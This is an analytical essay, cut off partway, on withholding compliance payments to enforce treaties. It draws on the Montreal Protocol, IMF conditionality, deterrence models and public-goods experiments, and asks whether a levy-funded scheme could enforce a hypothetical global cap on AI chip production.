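# Withholding Payments to Enforce Treaties, and Whether It Could Work for Limits on AI Chips and Training

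## What it means to withhold a payment from a treaty party

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the mid-1990s, its compliance committee recommended that Mauritania lose the status that entitled it to the treaty's funding, because the country had persistently failed to report its initial figures on those chemicals. Mauritania sent the overdue data within days, according to *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996).

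Withholding means delaying, reducing or cancelling a payment that a state expected, because the state has not met a condition. It presupposes conditionality, the rule that the payer releases money only if the recipient meets stated conditions. *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality* (Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza, 2023), a review of twenty years of research, uses a definition that requires an "explicit link" between the amount of aid and what the country must do. Without the word "explicit", the term would be too broad to be useful, because all aid rests on some agreement, membership or eligibility rule and would therefore count as conditional.

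A condition also has little effect unless the payer and recipient want different things, a point the review takes from the economists Bourguignon and Gunning. However, the review also covers interviews in small island states, where some governments welcomed conditions because they could then blame the donor for reforms they favoured but dared not push through alone.

### What withholding is not

Economic sanctions take away something that a state had before any bargain with the party imposing them, usually trade or access to finance. The Montreal Protocol includes a measure like this in addition to its funding. It requires parties to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, and Victor thinks this helps explain why so many joined. Sanctions can leave a state worse off than if it had never dealt with the other side, whereas stopping payments returns it roughly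 to where it would have been without the deal, minus whatever it has already spent on complying.

Unconditional aid can also stop, for instance when a donor's budget shrinks. This is a cut rather than a withheld payment, because the recipient has not broken any stated condition and can do nothing in particular to restore the aid.

A treaty body may also suspend a right, such as a vote or permission to trade. The state then loses influence or market access, but no money changes hands. Mauritania's case involved both money and rights. The status at stake, named after Article 5 of the Protocol, lets a developing country receive funding and follow looser rules, including ten extra years to phase out the main CFCs and halons. We therefore can't tell from this case how much of the pressure came from the money alone.

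Withholding a payment resembles forfeiting a deposit, since in both cases someone else holds the money when the breach is discovered. But a deposit is the state's own money, handed over at the start as a pledge of good behaviour, whereas a withheld payment never reached the state. The difference matters in practice for poor countries, which may have nothing to deposit.

Finally, a member state can withhold money from the treaty body by refusing to pay its dues. This was common in the early years of the Montreal Protocol. Victor puts the unpaid contributions to its fund at 119 million dollars, or 22 per cent of what the parties had agreed. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of the unpaid sum. Those three countries were then asking for money to help them comply, and the other parties quietly set the arrears aside. This was easier to do because the parties had not settled whether contributions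 were compulsory; most donors thought they were, but the United States did not.

Lawyers who write about environmental treaties have tended to treat assistance and punishment as alternatives. Gündling (1996), in *Compliance Assistance in International Environmental Law*, argues that assistance works better than sanctions for most developing countries, because a rule is useless when those it binds lack the means to follow it. Matz (2002), in *Environmental Financing*, adds that trade sanctions and the withdrawal of privileges can drive developing states out of an agreement, and that such measures can work only on states that lack the will to comply. She reserves pressure for the rare state that receives help and still fails to comply.

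Withholding fits badly into this division because it uses the assistance itself as the penalty. Stopping the money makes compliance less likely if a government wants to comply but cannot afford to, though it may be the right response if the government can comply but would rather not. The payer needs to know which case it is dealing with, and often won't.

### The institutions that pay

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to phase out ozone-depleting substances (ODS), such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and the halons in fire extinguishers. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, says 99.5 per cent of ODS have been phased out so far. A ten-member Implementation Committee reviews cases of non-compliance and makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which includes all member states and makes the decisions.

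The Multilateral Fund, founded in 1991, is the Protocol's own fund and pays only for work in developing countries. The parties refill it every three years. According to the Fund, its budget grew from 160 million dollars for 1991–1993 to 965 million for 2024–2026. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed on 695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it carried over from money the Fund had not spent. Individual countries receive far less. Mauritania, for example, has about 2.4 million dollars of approved funding, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

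The Global Environment Facility (GEF) is a separate fund that serves several environmental treaties. GEF (2026) reports 186 participant countries and more than 27 billion dollars of financing since 1991. The GEF funded ozone projects in the transition countries, the formerly communist states of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, because they did not count as developing countries and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund.

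The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are running short of money to pay what they owe abroad. It is an imperfect stand-in for a treaty fund, because its money is a loan and its conditions concern economic policy, but it has a long record of conditional payment. Guillaumont and colleagues describe a dataset of over 55,000 conditions that the IMF imposed on 131 countries between 1980 and 2014.

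### From promise to tranche

All these schemes follow the same steps. A payer promises money on a condition. The recipient reports what it has done, or an inspector checks. A reviewing body then judges whether the recipient has met the condition, and the payer releases or refuses the next instalment of the grant or loan.

The IMF has the most elaborate version. A government sets out its programme in a letter of intent. It must take some steps, called prior actions, before the IMF's Executive Board approves the loan or completes a review. It must then meet quantitative performance criteria, which are measurable limits on things it controls, such as borrowing or foreign currency reserves. Structural benchmarks cover reforms that are hard to quantify. The Board reviews progress at intervals, and the IMF pays out the loan in instalments following those reviews.

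When a country misses a criterion, the Board can grant a waiver and pay anyway if it believes the programme will still succeed, for example because the miss was small or the government is already correcting it. Guinea-Bissau recently received a waiver. The broadcaster Channel Africa reported that the country had missed several quantitative targets and delayed or skipped many reforms, but that the Board completed two reviews and released 3.2 million dollars.

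The IMF was firmer with Pakistan. According to the newspaper Dawn, IMF staff recorded 11 critical slippages in Pakistan's programme, and the IMF turned two others, which were more serious and repeated, into prior actions. The Board would not approve anything until Pakistan had dealt with both. One required Pakistan to publish an assessment of governance and corruption, which it did. Two cases don't show how often the IMF waives conditions, but they do show that, under the same rules, it can waive a missed condition for one country and delay the next payment to another until the condition is met.

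The Montreal Protocol's version is cruder. In 1994 the Meeting of the Parties decided to cut funding to countries that did not report baseline data, the initial figures used to measure later reductions. Countries had a year to report after the Multilateral Fund had approved their programme and projects to strengthen their administration had started. The Secretariat tracks who has reported, and the Implementation Committee recommends what to do. The Committee cannot stop a payment, but up to the end of 1995 the Meeting of the Parties had never departed much from its advice. The GEF made its funding for Belarus, Russia and Ukraine conditional on the same Committee's approval of each country's plan for returning to compliance.

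The condition covered baseline data but not the annual reports that countries also owe, which Victor describes as chronically late and incomplete. The Multilateral Fund's staff also never brought a case of non-compliance to the Committee. Victor suspects that they saw their job as getting money to recipients, who need steady funding to finish projects. Any fund that must both spend its budget and enforce compliance among its recipients seems likely to face this problem.

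The reporting step was also weak, because the Committee never tested the accuracy of any data in those years. It dealt only with missing data, although the Secretariat checked whether incoming figures looked reasonable. In 1995 five developing countries were above the consumption limit for Article 5 status and would have lost their funding as a result. Kuwait then reported a typographical error in its halon figures, Lebanon disputed the population statistics, and both dropped back below the limit. The corrections may have been honest, but a state's right to the money depended on numbers it supplied itself, and nobody formally challenged them.

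### When the condition applies, and what the money is for

A payer can require compliance before it pays anything, or it can pay in tranches and check compliance along the way. Koch, a political scientist whose typology Guillaumont and colleagues set out, calls these ex-ante and ex-post conditionality. Accession to the European Union is ex-ante, because a candidate must reform before it gets the benefits of membership. The recipient then bears the early costs and has to trust that the reward will come. With ex-post conditions, the payer takes the early risk, since it may pay for promises that the recipient later breaks, but it can still withhold the remaining tranches.

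Withholding depends mostly on ex-post payments, because a state has to expect a payment before anyone can withhold it. In practice, ex-post and ex-ante payments overlap. Pakistan's prior actions, for example, were conditions it had to meet before receiving a payment, but they applied partway through a programme that had already begun paying out.

What the payment is for matters at least as much. Many environmental funds cover incremental costs, meaning the extra expense of complying compared with carrying on as before. Matz treats this as a form of compensation, either for the industrialised world's past over-use of natural resources or for treaty restrictions that hinder a poor country's development. A fund can instead pay for results, such as a fixed sum for each tonne of a chemical that a country stops using, whatever the country spent to stop. A third option, between these two, is to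 pay for measures such as passing a law or adopting a budget rule, which is the traditional form of conditionality in development lending.

Suppose converting a factory costs a million dollars and a fund pays exactly that, so the country breaks even. If the fund stops paying halfway, the country can stop converting and lose very little. Threatening to withhold payment therefore has little force unless the payment is well above cost, which gives the country a surplus to lose. Even then, whether the threat deters cheating depends on the chance of detection and the payer's willingness to act.

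Paying for results has other advantages. The European Commission has favoured it, arguing that governments take more responsibility for reforms when they choose the means themselves. But it is hard to do, because the payer has to separate what the government achieved from the effects of luck or the world economy. Guillaumont and colleagues conclude that practical difficulties like this are why donors seldom use the method today. They also summarise a companion study by Dijkstra, who found that the method had a mixed record but worked better where somebody independent verified the indicators and where the threat to withhold money was credible.

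### Scarcity rent as a source of payments

The money in all the schemes above comes from government contributions or, at the IMF, from a pool that borrowers repay. A limit on AI chip production could in principle generate its own funding.

An AI chip is a processor built to do a huge number of simple calculations at once. Developers install thousands of them in data centres to train an AI model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run it. A global cap on chip output would be an agreement among states to limit how many of these chips, or how much total computing capacity, the world's factories may produce in a year. States might want a cap to slow the development of the most powerful systems or to keep track of who can build them.

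If the cap lies below what buyers want, they bid against each other for the chips that exist, and the price climbs until demand has shrunk to the permitted number. The cost of making a chip need not change at all. The gap that opens up is the scarcity rent: the part of the price above the cost of supply, normal profit included, that exists because output is capped. A chip that costs 10,000 dollars to supply and sells for 25,000 under a cap carries a rent of 15,000. (This assumes that competition would otherwise hold the price near 10,000. A maker with few rivals may charge far more than cost without any cap, and that margin is market power and does not count as scarcity rent.)

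A levy could move the rent into a common fund instead of leaving it with whoever holds the right to produce. A levy of up to 15,000 dollars a chip need not raise the price, because the cap and strong demand have already pushed the price to 25,000. Above 15,000, the maker would sell at a loss, and legal output would fall short of the cap. With a hypothetical cap of one million chips a year, a levy of 12,000 dollars on each would raise 12 billion dollars annually. By comparison, the Multilateral Fund's largest budget so far was 965 million dollars for three years.

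The fund could then make compliance payments, which go to a state because it keeps to the treaty, whether or not they cover the cost of complying. Payment would follow the usual sequence of reports or inspections, a judgement, and the release or refusal of the next tranche. The fund would depend less on donors who may fall behind with their contributions, but heavily on the few states that host the factories and would have to collect the levy.

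No such cap, levy or fund exists, so any judgment about how withholding would work for chips has to rest on analogy with existing schemes. The ozone treaty suggests that a cap could lead to smuggling. Once the Protocol had made CFCs and halons scarce, some became as valuable as illegal drugs, in Victor's comparison, and people smuggled them. US customs officers found import papers that passed off newly made chemicals as recycled ones. The 15,000 dollars in the example would tempt people in the same way, because a secret factory that could make the chip for 10,000 dollars and sell it at the capped price would keep the difference.

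## When the threat to stop paying should deter cheating: the theory

The owner of that secret factory would be weighing a profit now against what they might lose later if discovered. A government that receives compliance payments faces the same choice. It has to consider how much it would gain from the breach, how likely anyone is to notice, whether the payer would then stop paying, and how much it values money due in later years.

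### A gain that comes every year

Suppose a fund pays a state an amount B at the start of each year for keeping to a treaty. The state could gain G a year by cheating, for example by selling a banned chemical. The chance that somebody discovers the cheating in a given year is p. After a discovery, the fund stops all later payments with probability q, and otherwise keeps paying. A year of cheating therefore ends the payments with probability pq.

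The state values money now more than money later. Let d be what a dollar due next year is worth to it today. If d is 0.9, a dollar due next year is worth 90 cents today, a dollar due in two years is worth 81 cents, and so on.

This year's payment has already arrived when the state decides, so cheating puts only the later ones at risk. Their value today is dB + d²B + d³B and so on, which adds up to dB/(1 − d). With d at 0.9 that is nine times B. One year of cheating earns G and loses the whole stream with probability pq, so the state complies if

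pq × dB/(1 − d) ≥ G

or, rearranged,

B ≥ G(1 − d)/(dpq).

The condition is the same for a state that plans to cheat every year until it loses the payments, provided its gains from cheating end at that point too. With d at 0.9, the payment has to be at least this large:

| Chance of discovery (p) | Chance the payer then stops (q) | Yearly payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.56G |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.85G |
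| 0.02 | 1 | 5.6G |

A payment of slightly more than half the yearly gain from cheating is enough to deter it if inspectors find one breach in five and the payer never relents. If the payer relents seven times out of ten, the fund needs more than three times as much money for the same effect. Only the product of p and q matters, so doubling the share of breaches that inspectors find does not improve deterrence if the payer becomes half as likely to act on them.

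The result also depends heavily on the government's patience. A government that expects to lose office soon might value next year's dollar at only 50 cents, which would raise the payment needed in the top row from 0.56G to 5G. *Cooperation Deterrence and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* models how domestic regulators deal with firms, and there too cooperation works only with firms that care enough about future encounters to give up the short-term gains from evasion.

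The harshest penalty the payer can impose is to stop paying permanently. If the payer instead suspends payments for two years and then resumes, the state risks losing 1.71B rather than 9B, and the top row becomes 2.9G. The state loses even less if the payer delays a tranche and pays it later, as the IMF can do.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) worked through a similar problem for trade, where the penalty is a return to high tariffs. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to equal cuts. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A penalty lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even a permanent end to cooperation can deter cheating only on cuts of up to about 37 per cent. To deter cheating, the penalty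 must take away at least what the violator gained. It need not match the harm done to others, which is a question of fairness.

### A prize won once

In some breaches, a state seeks something it needs to obtain only once, such as a working weapon, rather than a steady income. Let W be the value of that prize and s the chance of winning it in any year when nobody stops the attempt. Let r = pq, and assume now that the attempt ends when the payer cuts the state off.

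In the first year the state wins with probability s(1 − r). With probability (1 − r)(1 − s) it neither wins nor gets stopped, and it can try again the next year with the same odds. Adding up all the years, its chance of ever winning is

s(1 − r)/(1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)).

The full stream of payments, this year's included, is worth B/(1 − d). The state complies if

B/(1 − d) ≥ W × s(1 − r)/(1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)).

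If s is 0.3, d is 0.9 and r is 0.6, the chance of ever winning is one in six, and the yearly payment B must be about 1.7 per cent of the prize W. If r is instead 0.06, the chance of winning is about 82 per cent and B must be about 8.2 per cent of W, which makes the whole stream of payments worth about 82 per cent of the prize. A tenfold fall in r raises the required payment only about fivefold, because the chance of winning cannot go above one. In the yearly model the required payment has no such ceiling.

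A cheating state keeps collecting payments until somebody stops it, but the formula behind these percentages counts the whole stream as lost from the moment the state starts trying to win the prize. If we count the payments it collects before then, discount a prize won in later years, and assume that winning ends the payments, because success is visible or because the state then leaves the treaty, the two figures rise only slightly, to 1.9 and 9.2 per cent. If the state can win in secret and keep drawing its payments, they become 2.2 and 52 per cent. When discovery and enforcement are weak, then, the low estimate depends almost entirely on whether success reveals the cheating.

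### What the model leaves out

The yearly formula assumes that a state stops gaining from its breach once the payments end. Often the gains will continue, because a state that has lost the payments has no further financial reason to comply and may cheat openly. If it keeps earning G every year after the cut-off, the payment must be larger by a full G, so the top row of the table becomes 1.56G. G includes any compliance costs the state avoids by cheating, so a payment that only covers the cost of complying can never meet this stricter condition, however good the inspectors are.

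Yang (2006), in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, describes the same weakness in expelling members from environmental and human rights treaties. Expulsion frees the offender from the treaty's burdens and makes the original breach worse.

The model also treats a state as a single decision-maker. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that governments sign environmental treaties, but the treaties aim to change private behaviour, such as generating power or driving cars. A finance ministry may receive B while a factory owner pockets G. Even if the ministry very much wants to keep the payments, it may be unable to find or close the factory.

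This analysis also leaves out other penalties for cheating. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Chayes and Chayes argue that building a forbidden system would have provoked a hostile reaction across the board and damaged cooperation for years. A state with that much to lose could be deterred with a smaller payment, or with none.

### Five conditions

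Withholding payments can deter a state from breaching a treaty only if the money is worth more to the state than the gain from breaching, someone would detect the breach, the payer would actually stop paying, the state could not replace the money, and the state is able to comply.

Size has to include everything the state can gain and everything it would lose. A fund can raise B or, if it can find a way, reduce G. Control of oil pollution at sea is an example of size, visibility and follow-through all changing. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited what tankers could discharge, and discharges ran at roughly three to thirty times the limit. A later agreement required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could now turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. According to the political scientist Ronald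 Mitchell, whose study they draw on, a day's detention cost an operator about 20,000 dollars, far more than a typical fine. Inspectors can also check a tank in port, whereas oil spilled at night in mid-ocean is hard to trace. Because the new rules made all these changes at once, the case can't separate their effects.

A government may fail to detect a breach, or detect it and fail to respond. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships after the First World War. According to Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held back its response to those it knew about or suspected. It also matters who does the inspecting. Sippel and Neuhoff (2008), in *Lessons from conditionality provisions for south-north cooperation on climate policy*, report that World Bank staff who evaluate their own programmes may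 overestimate what they have achieved, and recommend an independent monitor.

A state that can find the money elsewhere loses less than B when payments stop. If another donor would replace half of any withheld payment, the payment has to double to have the same effect. Sippel and Neuhoff give this as a possible reason why aid from single governments does badly at getting recipients to carry out agreed policies, since recipients can choose among several donors. A treaty fund with no rival avoids the problem only if no outside power sees an advantage in replacing the money.

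Ability to comply is the condition that a model of cheating most easily hides. Suppose a state that honestly tries to comply still breaks the rule in a share e of years, because it can't control its factories, and the payer can't tell this from cheating. The condition becomes

B ≥ G(1 − d + der)/(dr(1 − e)).

If e is one half and the other values are as in the top row of the table, the payment needed to deter cheating rises from 0.56G to 2.1G, because honest effort now protects the money only some of the time and so is worth less to the state. If e is one, no payment works. Help with inspections, training or equipment lowers e, which makes the threat stronger.

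### Why payers keep paying

Most penalties also hurt the party that imposes them. A trade embargo, for instance, hurts exporters on both sides. Withholding payment saves the payer money, yet payers are often reluctant to do it.

Part of the reason is what the economist James Buchanan called the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor wants to threaten to stop helping unless the recipient makes an effort, but if the recipient makes none, stopping would hurt the people the donor wants to help. The recipient knows this and has less reason to try. Sippel and Neuhoff find this problem in aid for health care and poverty reduction, where donors struggle to respond when recipients break the conditions. They add that donors keep paying friends and strategic allies, and that interrupting payments may wreck a half-finished project.

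A treaty fund faces a version of this dilemma. Before a breach, the fund wants the state to believe that it will stop paying. After the breach, payment can still buy the state's future compliance. If that compliance is worth more than B, the fund does better in this one case by forgiving the state and paying again. It has a reason to refuse only if it considers how paying would affect later breaches, by this state or by others that are watching.

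One way around the dilemma is to give the payer a reason to withhold money when a country breaks its promises. The economist Jakob Svensson, whose work on conditional aid Sippel and Neuhoff cite, proposed that donors promise a total sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. Money withheld from one country then goes to another, so a donor that pays a country despite its broken promises has to take the money from one that kept its promises. This works only if donors can fairly compare the countries' performance and the countries don't agree among themselves to do as little as possible.

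The payer may also gain directly from compliance. Sippel and Neuhoff suggest that the European Union was more credible towards candidate countries than aid donors were, because existing members would have to live with the results of admitting a state that had not reformed. In their qualitative comparison, the programmes that responded most firmly to broken conditions also had the best compliance, with the EU ahead of the IMF and the IMF ahead of the World Bank. That fits the model, but membership of the EU is also a far bigger reward than a loan, so firmness may not be the cause. (The statistical work on IMF lending, which comes later, tests payers' resolve more directly.)

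When many states share the decision, each has a reason to leave it to the others. Yang calls enforcement a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it. A state that pushes for a penalty risks a quarrel with the offender, while all the parties benefit from the stronger treaty. Yang argues that international law already allows some strongly coercive measures, but that states seldom use them. For example, there were significant breaches of the treaty on trade in endangered species in its first thirty years, yet no party used its formal procedure for judging disputes. A common fund could help if it stopped payments automatically unless its members voted to continue. If stopping payments needs a vote, the offender has to win over only enough members to block it.

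It also matters when states agree on a penalty. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, argues that the ozone treaty's parties weakened its compliance procedure by designing it only after most of their commitments were in place. By then, the countries that feared strong enforcement would accept only a soft version.

### Why recipients doubt later payments

The calculations so far assume that a state that complies will certainly be paid, but a recipient may have good reasons to doubt this. The fund's contributors may fall behind on their payments, as many of the Multilateral Fund's did in its early years, or a new government in a donor country may refuse to honor its predecessor's promise. The payer may also invent new conditions once the recipient has closed its factories and has little left to bargain with.

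Suppose the recipient thinks the fund has a one in five chance of collapsing each year, whatever the recipient does. A dollar promised for next year is then worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 cents. The payment needed in the top row of the table rises from 0.56G to 1.94G, about three and a half times as much, even though the inspectors and the payer's resolve have not changed. A threat to stop paying deters cheating only if the state also believes it will be paid when it complies, so a fund that tries to look tough by being unpredictable weakens its own threat.

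Sippel and Neuhoff report that interruptions in aid create uncertainty that undermines reform, but they also conclude that ex-ante conditions, under which the recipient acts first and is paid later, have proved more effective so far. Placing the money with a neutral third party beforehand would reassure the recipient, and a deposit from the recipient state would reassure the payer. The next section covers experiments with deposits.

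### Paying for threats

The model assumes that a state is tempted to cheat and calculates how much money would stop it. A state that knows this has an incentive to look tempted. If a fund sets its payments by the formula, a government that convinces the fund that G is 100 million dollars instead of 10 million gets ten times the money. To do this, it might exaggerate its plans, refuse to close an idle plant, or commit a small breach and wait for an offer. Sippel and Neuhoff note that recipients can set conditions too, since a developing country could stop cutting its emissions if rich countries interrupt their transfers. That may be fair when the rich countries broke the deal, but a government that only wants more money could make the same threat.

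Equal payments would remove the reward for looking dangerous, but they would cost more. Suppose nine states could each gain 10 million dollars a year by cheating and a tenth could gain 100 million. With the values in the top row, payments fitted to each state's temptation would cost about 106 million a year in total. Paying every state what the most tempted one requires would cost about 556 million. The fund could also base payments on something states can't easily alter, such as population or past output, but it would then overpay some states and fail to deter others.

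The fund could solve the problem by refusing ever to raise a payment in response to a threat, if states believed it would keep refusing. But the fund faces the same dilemma as the Samaritan. When a threatened breach would do serious harm and a modest payment would prevent it, paying looks sensible each time, but each payment encourages other states to make similar threats.

### Help or penalties

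All of this matters only if states break treaties because they gain from it. Chayes and Chayes doubt that this is the usual reason. They assume that states generally comply. They accept that nobody can prove or disprove this statistically, but think it more useful for improving compliance than assuming that states constantly weigh whether to cheat. Officials have too little time to reconsider every commitment, so they tend to follow the established rule. States spend years negotiating treaties to suit their interests, and need not sign them. Most governments, like most people, feel some obligation to obey the law.

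When states do fail to comply, Chayes and Chayes blame three things more often than deliberate defiance: unclear treaty language, a lack of money or skill, and the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their yearly consumption of CFCs. A group of experts concluded that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help. Sand (1996), in *Institution-Building to Assist Compliance with International Environmental Law*, accepts this explanation and concludes that the right response is to remove the causes rather than to coerce. He adds that recent environmental agreements recognise that countries in need are entitled to assistance. If a poor country is entitled to assistance, a fund will find it harder to justify withholding it as a penalty.

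Writers call this the managerial school. Its claims have become stronger over time. *On Compliance* acknowledges that states sometimes cheat on purpose, but a later book by the same two authors, which Yang quotes, dismisses the effort to put sanctions into treaties as "largely a waste of time". According to Downs in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the school holds that formal enforcement provisions are almost irrelevant.

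Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and enforcement rare, but argue that this tells us little about whether enforcement is needed, because states choose which treaties to sign. If they can't or won't enforce a demanding treaty, they may sign an easy one and comply with it perfectly. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a board member who finds that school orchestras whose rehearsals have been cut by three quarters make no more mistakes than the rest, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestras with less practice chose easier music.

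In their account, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Victor finds the same pattern in environmental law. A 1985 agreement required European states to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, and several complied almost as soon as they signed because they were already cleaning up city air. Downs and colleagues even put the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties, citing economists who thought it mainly formalised cuts polluters were prepared to make voluntarily. If they are right, the ozone treaty's good overall record is weak evidence about agreements that require real sacrifices. Their argument would apply less to countries for which the phase-out was expensive.

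Chayes and Chayes wrote before Downs and colleagues made the charge of shallowness, but their view that a weak treaty can be a first step offers a reply. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no binding cuts. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required states to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out. The managerial school can also say that a treaty which needs constant enforcement was probably a bad bargain from the start, because it didn't reflect the interests of the states bound by it.

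The other side replies that enforcement has usually grown as commitments have deepened. Under the old world trade agreement, members had used authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also gave the new World Trade Organization a procedure that approves retaliation unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe states would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this protection. The sequence fits their theory, but it can't show what the states would have signed without the new procedure.

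Downs and colleagues also point to breaches that neither confusion nor poverty can explain. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than Japan had announced, and rich members of the old trade agreement repeatedly broke its rules to please domestic industries. But the researchers say they chose these cases as counterexamples and not because they were typical. The examples refute the claim that deliberate cheating hardly matters, but a treaty fund cannot use them to estimate how many of its recipients cheat.

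Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They also admit that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system had already changed what Moscow wanted.

The two sides disagree most sharply about discovery. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of being found out deters a state even if no sanctions follow, because it lowers the expected benefit of cheating. That is plausible when exposure ruins the scheme, for example because the other parties can respond before the cheating state gains any advantage. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. They are right about compliance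 payments, because if q is zero, none of the money is at risk however likely discovery is.

One of the Chayeses' own examples supports the same conclusion. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of the treaty on missile defences. The United States stayed in the treaty, raised the matter for years and linked it to progress on future arms agreements. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes cite the episode to show that a treaty can survive a serious violation without anyone seriously considering withdrawal. But the United States was also withholding something the Soviet Union wanted until it complied. We can't tell from this case how much of the result was due to that and how much to patient argument.

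Victor's reading of the ozone treaty partly supports both sides. The treaty's compliance procedure, with its small rewards and penalties, could handle relatively minor violations. But the few countries that broke the rules brazenly, such as Russia, changed course only in response to large compensation programmes and threats of trade sanctions, both of which came from outside that procedure.

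## Laboratory experiments on rewards, penalties and forfeited deposits

In a laboratory, researchers can let some groups of players punish each other, bar other groups from doing so, and keep everything else the same. They can't make that kind of comparison with a real dispute, such as the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, because nobody can rerun it without the pressure to see whether patient argument would have been enough.

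Most of these experiments use a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The pot grows, and everyone shares it equally whether or not they contributed. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by giving nothing. A state is in a similar position when it wants others to honour a treaty that it breaks itself.

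### Rewards and fines

In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) put 144 students at Indiana University into groups of four that stayed together for twenty rounds. Each player received six tokens per round, worth 10 cents each if kept. A token put into a shared pot paid 5 cents to each of the four players, so it earned the group 20 cents but left the giver 5 cents worse off.

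After ten rounds, three quarters of the groups got a second stage. Each player received six more tokens, to keep or to spend on the others. In some groups each token spent took 10 cents from another player, in some it gave that player 10 cents, and in the rest the spender could choose either. Players saw how much each of the others had put in, but could not recognise the same person from one round to the next. The students earned about 29 dollars for an hour, including 5 dollars for turning up.

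The table covers the last ten rounds and is calculated from the averages that Sefton and colleagues published for each group. A player could earn at most 180 cents a round.

| What players could do | Share contributed, rounds 11–20 | Share contributed, last round | Earnings per player per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43% | 31% | 146 cents |
| Fine only | 59% | 51% | 125 cents |
| Reward only | 59% | 20% | 156 cents |
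| Both | 73% | 64% | 156 cents |

Rewards and fines raised average contributions equally, but spending on rewards fell from 41 per cent of players' extra tokens at first to 3 per cent in the final round. Spending on fines fell more slowly, from 31 to 16 per cent. Contributions in the groups with rewards fell steeply from round 17 and ended below those in groups that had never had rewards.

Recipients did respond to the rewards. After a reward of one token, the recipient typically gave about one token more in the next round, whereas a fine of one token added only about a tenth of a token. The problem seems to have been that the payers gave up. Sefton and colleagues note that a promised reward must be paid every time it works, whereas a threat that works need never be carried out. The rewards also followed no clear rule, since players who gave far more than the average got no more than those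 who gave slightly more than the average. A treaty fund with published conditions and its own income might avoid both problems.

Each token spent on a fine destroyed 20 cents, half of it the punisher's own money, and players who could only fine each other earned less than players with no second stage. Withholding a payment destroys no money, so the groups with rewards are more like a treaty fund. In those groups, the prospect of losing a reward did not sustain contributions until the end.

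With only nine groups in each condition, chance could explain some of the differences. Groups with both tools clearly contributed more than groups with neither, but the difference was borderline for rewards and not statistically significant for fines alone. Six further groups had both tools but read neutrally worded instructions. They contributed only about 40 per cent, though they had given less before getting the tools, about 30 per cent against 59 per cent in the original groups.

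In *The Carrot or the Stick* (2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2003), Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund also found that combining rewards and punishments worked best. Their game has two players and no common pot. A proposer divides 2.40 dollars and must offer the responder at least 40 cents. The responder can then pay to change the proposer's earnings, at a price of one cent for every five cents added or removed. Some responders could only add, some could only remove, some could do both and some neither. Each person made ten decisions and never met the same partner twice, so responders could not profit from changing a proposer's later behavior. They were still willing to pay for both rewards and punishments.

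In this game, rewards alone had little influence on cooperation and punishments alone had some, but Andreoni and colleagues call the effect of combining them dramatic. If that carries over to treaties, a fund might work best alongside a separate penalty, such as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions.

Other researchers have found rewards more useful. *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* (Yong, 2009) describes a public goods experiment by David Rand of Harvard in which both rewards and penalties raised cooperation over many rounds, but groups that could reward each other earned far more. The results may differ because a reward in the Indiana game was worth no more to the recipient than it cost the giver, and because players, unlike states, could not build a reputation for returning favours.

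Payments may also weaken other kinds of pressure. Fuster and Meier argue that when people receive money for contributing, they punish free riders less, and contributions can fall even while the money is still offered. A treaty fund would have the same effect if its members stopped criticising violators because they saw compliance as the fund's responsibility.

### Deposits that players put up themselves

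Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, proposed a scheme in which the players provide the penalty money themselves. Before the game starts, each player may pay a deposit to a neutral holder. If everyone pays, players who then contribute their agreed share get their deposits back, and the others forfeit theirs. If any player refuses, the holder returns the other deposits and the group plays the game without deposits.

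Suppose the four Indiana players agree to put in all six tokens. If they all do so, each earns 120 cents. A player who keeps the tokens while the others contribute makes 60 cents from the tokens and 90 from the pot, or 150 in total. Cheating therefore gains 30 cents, and a deposit of 31 cents is enough to stop it, because the cheat ends up with 119. In general the deposit must exceed

(a − b) × c

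where c is the agreed contribution, a is what each unit costs the giver, and b is the part of its benefit that comes back to the giver.

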